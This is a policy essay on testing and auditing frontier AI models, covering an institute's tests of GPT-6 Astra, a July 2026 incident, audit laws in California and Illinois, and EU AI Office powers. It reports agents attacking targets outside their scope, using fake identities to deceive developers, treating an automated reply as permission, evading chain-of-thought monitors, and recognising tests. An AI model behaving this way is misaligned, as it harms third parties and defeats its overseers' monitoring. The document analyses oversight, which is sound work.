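The institute's September test of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable public model, examined conduct more than skill. The testers gave Astra a simulated security exercise and observed whether it attacked software outside the exercise. They had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. Astra completed a software supply chain attack, which corrupts code that others depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra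 also invented identities to deceive simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

The testers then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on targets outside that scope. It often sent a request for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. In some runs it treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never sent such requests. A human supervisor who refused permission might have stopped some of these attacks, so the 29.2% figure partly reflects the lack of a supervisor.

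OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI and the institute could both be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse in a security exercise that resembles the incidents of July. This is a good reason to have a second tester, since the tests a developer chooses can miss the setting where its model behaves worst.

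The institute tested Astra before release but published these results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model. It could not have delayed the release even if it had reached a damning conclusion in August.

### The incident of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, the institute's own tests led AI agents to act against real people and organisations. The testers were comparing an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet (AISI's *Incident Report*).

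Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm in the real world, but conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided thanks to human vigilance.

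On the morning of 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. In some runs a faulty prompt had made the task appear impossible without going outside its scope, but other agents had correct instructions and misbehaved anyway. As OpenAI points out, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

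The institute had reason to expect such actions. On 21 July, four days before the first of them, it had reported that every model in its cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, counting out-of-scope and expressly prohibited actions as cheating (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)). The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had run such agents without restricting their network access, but not that they attacked real targets. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open network access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

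A body that looks for dangerous behaviour has to create conditions in which that behaviour can occur. It works with the least restricted versions of the most capable models, so its laboratory can be more dangerous than the public product. The maintainers whom the agents tried to deceive had not agreed to be part of an experiment. An ethics committee could have stopped a medical study that exposed strangers in this way, but no outside authority had to approve the institute's test. The institute discovered the problem itself, disclosed it on 4 August (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)) and chose METR, a non-profit evaluator, to review it. That was unusually open, but the institute still decided how much others would learn. An oversight body that tests models should have to meet at least the containment rules it would set for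 a developer, and someone else should check that it does.

The institute has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and a specific justification for every grant of internet access. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute ran Zero Energy with the internet off. But a sealed network resembles the real world less and gives a model more signs that it is in a test.

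### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers give an agent the same kind of task n times and it never takes a forbidden action. Let p be the failure rate, the true chance of a forbidden action in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If p were any higher, n clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time.

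If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. After ten clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. After 300, testers can claim a rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, they need about 474 runs, instead of 300, to claim a rate below 1%.

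Even low failure rates matter because people use these systems so widely. If an agent handles a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures a day, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 still means 100. That might be tolerable if the failures were misplaced files, but not if they were attacks on other people's software.

Long tasks make large samples expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, and 30,000 would cost about $5 million for one model on one test. Running the 30,000 one after another would take about 53 years. The institute could run many at once if it had enough machines and enough time with the model before release. Public testers can therefore find frequent failures fairly cheaply by repeating runs, but repetition alone makes it close to impossible to rule out rare failures in long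 tasks.

The July runs show how easily independence can fail. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind, so one run could affect the next. For the 44 clean runs from five models, the formula would give an upper bound of almost 7%, but only if one could treat the five models as one and ignore what the runs had in common.

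### When a model recognises the test

The problem is more serious if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Clean runs may then be due to the model recognising the test, and repeating the test does not change that. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 30 of 300 clean runs then show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in real situations is about 3/30, or 10%, instead of 1%. If the model recognises every test, even 30,000 clean runs set no upper bound on that rate. Testers usually do not know how often the model recognises a test.

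An agent that recognises a simulation might also behave worse than it would in reality, for example by attacking because nobody can get hurt. An agent that mistakes the real world for an exercise might likewise do things it would otherwise avoid. After the July incident, the institute could not establish when the agents had understood that their actions were real. It named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results, so Astra's rate of 29.2% could be too high or too low as an estimate of its behaviour on the live internet. The institute's review of the transcripts, together with earlier incidents, suggested that the behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

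Evidence that models can notice or exploit a test has grown over the past year. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. In April 2026 it described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated test environment. Despite the testers' precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, and an agent with that information could easily infer that it was being tested.

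OpenAI's system card for Astra gives further reason for caution. When OpenAI told the model to underperform without being noticed, it evaded the monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI did not report that Astra deliberately underperforms without being told to, but testers have relied on such reasoning to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability" across settings.

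Testers can respond by making tests more realistic and varied, and the institute found that information from earlier incidents helped it design them. It acknowledged that tests designed this way find only kinds of failure that have already occurred, and called detecting new kinds an urgent and open technical question. An oversight body would therefore also need incident reports and monitoring records to learn what models do in ordinary use. The UK government is still considering a duty to report AI incidents, and Polo warns that it might apply only to the operators of essential services affected by them, and not to the AI companies.

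### For and against a tester without a veto

Supporters of the present arrangement can point to the access it has given the institute. Developers have shared unreleased models with their filters off, which they might resist doing for a body that could use the results to block a product. OpenAI says its voluntary work with the British and American testers led to joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse and quick repairs of the faults they found. The institute can send an engineer a list of weaknesses the same day, whereas a regulator with a veto would have to give reasons for a refusal and defend them in court, and the company's lawyers would scrutinise everything its engineers told the testers.

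OpenAI has an interest in praising an arrangement that leaves every decision to the company. The institute also depends on developers' goodwill, which gives them leverage, because a company it embarrasses may withhold its next model. So far there is little sign that this leverage has softened the institute's findings. The institute published the unflattering Astra results three days after the press reported that it might lose access to OpenAI's new models.

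The institute's findings can also influence governments. In November 2026 its directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee, set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. Tom Ough of the magazine UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, attributes the change to both the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

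None of this obliges a developer to do anything. Narayan advised companies that cannot adequately control the risks "do not release the system", but they can ignore this advice. The events of September are the strongest evidence against relying on goodwill. Anthropic could withhold a model without explanation, and a foreign government could close off access to two developers at once. Only diplomacy restored that access.

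Parliament could guarantee the institute access to models without giving it a veto over their release, by requiring developers to submit their most capable models for testing a fixed time before release in Britain. This would protect the institute from unexplained refusals and give it time to publish its findings before the public starts using a model. A company would also have less reason to hide problems from a tester that could not block its product. British law could not override a White House order to withhold a model from the institute, but a company that obeyed such an order would have to delay its British release. The requirement would still not stop a developer from releasing a model after an alarming test result.

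## Private auditors under state supervision

A government can leave the outside examination of AI developers to private organisations that it approves and supervises. California and Illinois passed laws of this kind in 2026. The state then doesn't need to build a staff like AISI's, but the company being examined usually pays the examiner.

### Regulatory markets

The theory behind this design comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argue that governments move too slowly and know too little to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack democratic legitimacy. They propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete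 to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

Suppose the government decides that household robots may cause at most 10 serious injuries a year for every million in use. One private regulator might inspect factories, and another might monitor the robots remotely. If the robots overseen by one regulator cause 40 serious injuries per million, the government will know within a year and can act.

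When disasters are rare, a government can't easily judge a private regulator by its track record. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, while a careless one lets it rise to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, under the good regulator and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, under the careless one. After ten years without a catastrophe, the government would therefore have very little evidence of which kind it had licensed. It would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

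Competition between regulators can also weaken oversight, because a developer may choose the one with the least demanding requirements. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on government supervision to prevent it.

### California: from private regulators to voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would have submitted a plan for addressing dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves beyond the developer's control. It would then have certified models that met its requirements and decertified those that did not. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have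 presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to take part and a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Suppose a company expects to lose $50 million a year in lawsuits and the presumption would reduce this to $30 million. A certificate is worth $20 million a year to the company. If a strict certifier demands changes that cost $15 million and a lenient one demands none, the company saves $15 million by choosing the lenient one.

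The legislature dropped the presumption and later planned a state commission to set standards for the auditors. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards for systems that go substantially beyond it. Amendments of 24 August 2026 removed the commission and its standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the cuts but still thought it premature for one state to create its own framework for verifiers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September.

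The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". These are auditors that the agency has recognised as having expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on standards.

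Companies do not have to hire a verifier. Those that do may pay market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The act gives verifiers no right of access, so they see only what the developer agrees to show them. They must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but need not disclose their findings about any developer. The act sets no consequence for a developer that receives a bad report.

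If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury may count the audit in the company's favour, but the company no longer starts with a legal presumption on its side. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier, or to hire any verifier at all.

### California's register of auditors

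AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates anyone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer, sell or conduct these audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors pay an annual fee and describe their services, certifications and standard procedures. The agency does not test their competence before issuing a registration number, but it can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem.

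An auditor may not examine its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its independence. It may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Its staff may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, auditors who hope to work for the company soon after the audit have a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and their state board investigates complaints against them.

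The auditor's report must describe each deficiency, whether the developer followed its own safety protocols, and any material gap in the access it gave the auditor. Reporting these gaps makes it harder for a developer to show an auditor only favourable records and then advertise a clean result. But the auditor delivers the report to the developer, and the act does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

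Neither Californian law requires developers to undergo audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. On this view, the state is training and sorting auditors before it creates demand for them, which seems sensible because few organisations can currently do the work.

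### Illinois: compulsory audits

Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits of large AI developers by independent third parties, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with one trillion parameters would cross the compute threshold at about 17 trillion fragments of training data. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models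 exceed the threshold now, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or escape from the developer's control.

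Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the Governor's signature, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but no state body approves the auditor beforehand. California's register will open a year after the first Illinois audits and will cover only audits for compliance with California law.

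The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but they also make it harder for the auditor to compare thousands of pages of test results or defend a finding the developer disputes.

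The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. An unfavourable report gives the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its own framework, but does not by itself stop a release or trigger a fine. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers, so publicity may be the greater deterrent.

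A more serious weakness is that the developer writes the framework it is audited against. Suppose a company promises to delay any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, but defines "expert-level" so narrowly that no model is likely to qualify. The company will pass if the auditor confirms that it ran the test and applied its definition. The act requires developers to publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes it difficult to weaken a framework quietly, but nobody has the power to order a stricter one.

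The audit does not protect developers from lawsuits, yet some developers supported the law. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and said that California, New York and Illinois were beginning to create a de facto national framework. Complying with broadly similar rules costs a company less than complying with different rules in every state. The Illinois text also lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, if that law requires equivalent audits.

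New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the act with California's 2025 transparency law because both rely on documents developers prepare themselves. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing specific safety tests into a statute, but a weaker one against audits, because an auditor can check whatever the developer has most recently promised.

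### Who pays the examiner, and who lets the examiner in

The three Illinois and Californian laws all allow the developer to pay the auditor and forbid or discourage arrangements that would compromise the auditor, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Each plant normally chose and paid its own environmental auditor, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors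 reported far more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Repeating a measurement of a chimney's emissions is also easier than repeating an audit of a company's safety culture. But a state could copy much of the arrangement. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act. It could collect audit fees the same way, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

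An examiner can depend on a developer for more than money. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, and METR investigated. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. It also relied on a model from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack. METR's report was unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the credits made its findings more favourable. Still, an investigator who needs the developer's model to read the evidence cannot easily continue if the developer withdraws it, and the model might share blind spots with the agents under investigation.

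In September 2026 the two leading American developers promised to go further and permanently embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company can watch training as it happens, talk to engineers and notice a problem months before an annual auditor would. There is a precedent in banking, where the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, has long stationed examiners inside the largest American banks. Those examiners, however, work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them.

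The pledges do not give outside evaluators that security, and Anthropic withheld its newest model from AISI in the same month it made its pledge. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor but has no legal force. State law could make the pledges binding. California already requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and Illinois will from 2028. A company that wrote embedded evaluators into its framework would break the law if it shut them out, at least until it published a revised framework.

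### A regulator modelled on the one for brokers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a public-private regulator for AI, modelled on the body that supervises American brokers. He told The Economist that if the United States acted alone, the rest of the world would join its system. At the time, the American government was improvising rules for each powerful new model.

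The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation, regulates brokers. Almost every firm that deals in securities with the American public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sets the exams that individual brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business, so membership works much like a licence. An AI regulator on this model would be far more powerful than a Californian verifier.

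FINRA receives no tax money. Its members fund it through charges based on their revenue, staff and trading, and through fees for particular services. Its board includes industry representatives, who contribute expertise, but governors from outside the industry outnumber them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has final authority over FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers.

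This has not prevented serious failures. A committee of FINRA's own board concluded in 2009 that its examiners had missed opportunities to uncover fraud by the financier Allen Stanford, despite receiving warnings about his firm. The SEC also failed to stop Bernard Madoff's much larger fraud despite repeated warnings. Public supervision of a private regulator helps only if the public supervisor is also competent.

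The AI industry lacks two features of the brokerage industry. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. If five developers each paid a fifth of an AI regulator's costs, expelling one would remove a fifth of its funding, and the regulator might hesitate to do it. The United States also has no public agency to supervise a private AI regulator as the SEC supervises FINRA. Congress would have to create one or give the role to an existing agency, because a private regulator without a public supervisor would amount to the industry regulating itself.

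In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the US Constitution probably barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. A private AI regulator would probably face a similar limit if it tried to shut down a developer. In an emergency, the public agency supervising it would need to be able to decide within hours.

### What happened when Boeing certified the 737 MAX

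Delegation has a longer history in aviation than in AI, and that history shows how badly it can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer to run a unit, staffed by the manufacturer's own employees, that checks designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff.

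Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

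Boeing had meanwhile changed MCAS so that it could operate at low speed and move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of regulators from several countries, found that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The FAA therefore knew too little about it to make an independent assessment.

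The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. This is an unusually direct form of regulatory capture, because the people who make findings for the regulator depend on the regulated company for their careers.

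The FAA also made a mistake on pilot training, a decision it had kept for itself, because it depended on Boeing for the facts. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own pilot-training specialists about how MCAS worked, and the manuals did not mention MCAS. An AI regulator that did all its own reviews would be just as exposed if developers supplied all its information.

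Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and members may speak to the agency directly. The act penalises managers who interfere with them and manufacturers that hide safety-critical information. Before delegating the review of certain new safety-critical features, the FAA must itself examine the underlying assumptions, including those about how pilots will react. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against unit members.

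### Why delegate at all, and on what terms

Congress tightened the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers but did not abolish it. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself. The engineers who best understand a new aircraft also tend to work for the company that designed it. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors, so that it could compare the two.

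The same reasoning applies more strongly to AI, because developers pay salaries few public bodies can match and a new model may need examination every few months. A state that refused to delegate might end up with no examination at all. Private auditors also have an advantage over Boeing's unit, because they are not on the developer's staff and can have other clients.

Aviation regulators delegate the job of applying detailed standards that grew out of decades of accident investigations. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for many dangers of frontier models none are. An AI auditor would therefore often have to decide what counts as safe as well as check whether a model meets that standard. The FAA's experience suggests that the state should decide what counts as safe while a capability is new, and delegate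 the checking once it understands what to check.

Several of the aviation safeguards of 2020 could carry over to AI with little change. The state could approve lead auditors by name, let them contact its staff confidentially, and penalise developers that pressure the auditors. AB 1405 already bars audit firms from retaliating against employees who report violations of the act to the state. Drawing on the history of MCAS, the state could also require a new examination whenever a developer substantially expands what a model can do or control, even if the model keeps its name.

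The most expensive safeguard is a public staff that can question the auditors' work. It can be smaller than the industry's, but it has to include people who can repeat a test, read a safety case critically and recognise when an auditor has missed something. Under the Illinois act, an emergency management agency and an Attorney General's office receive redacted audit reports. Unless the state hires such people, both offices will have to trust the auditor on most of what the reports contain.

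## The EU AI Office: supervising general-purpose models without a licence

The European Union supervises AI developers with its own officials instead of private auditors. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers do not need its permission to train or release a model, but they must report their most capable models, assess and reduce the risks, and answer the Commission's questions. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply or order their models off the market. Article 2 of the Act, as copied in ETO's archive of AI laws, applies these rules to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters.

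### From training to release

Suppose the company behind the household robot trains its own model, with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger that one of the most capable models will cause large-scale harm across the EU.

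*Article 52* of the AI Act requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers budget for computing power in advance, so the Commission should usually hear of a large model before its training ends. The notification does not start a waiting period. The company can use it to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the company must wait six months and bring new evidence before it can ask for a reassessment.

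The Act requires every provider, meaning a company that puts a model on the market, to write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the further duties for models with systemic risk. The robot company would have to test its model, partly by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the Commission's list of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list includes some of the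 ethical questions that AISI leaves to other bodies.

The Act sets no pass mark for these tests. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, supplies more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. The lawyer Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that does not sign has to comply in some other way. Under the safety chapter, developers decide how much risk they will accept, much as they do in Illinois, but in Europe the regulator can test the model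 itself and demand more.

### The powers in force since August 2026

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has to keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. The provider must answer, and it risks a fine if it doesn't or if its answers are misleading.

If the documents do not settle the matter, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to test the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the testers ask for everything the company's own employees can access, including the source code, the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the machines that host it. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the testers' activity, so that the company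 cannot train its model to pass their tests. AISI gets comparable access only when a developer agrees.

Outside experts can run the tests for the Commission. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in the previous 12 months, and the provider can object if it thinks an expert is not independent. Unlike in Illinois, the provider cannot choose its own examiner.

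*Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can request a withdrawal or recall without such an evaluation, as long as the step is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also negotiate first and make a provider's promises legally binding.

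The Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens a formal case. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to refusing a licence. The power appears in the implementing regulation but not in Articles 92 and 101, on which that regulation is based. A company that received such an order might therefore ask the courts whether the Commission was entitled to give itself the power.

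*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, hundreds of times the highest penalty in Illinois. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

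The Office investigates, but the Commission decides whether to fine. The Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Under general EU law, a provider can also ask the EU courts to annul an order to withdraw a model, but it must obey the order in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. Providers also have the procedural rights that EU market surveillance law gives makers of other products, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

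A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, according to the European Commission. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) specifies that an alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. Its alerts resemble the expert trigger in Wilson's proposed treaty, but the treaty would have required states to act, and the Commission may decide to do nothing.

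### What the Office has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

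Two weeks later, the Commission began to publicly mention its strongest power, which is to recall a model. Asked on 11 September about the attacks by OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could use this power in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Its main case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into outside organisations during tests that summer. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 6 November the Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI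 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She added that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

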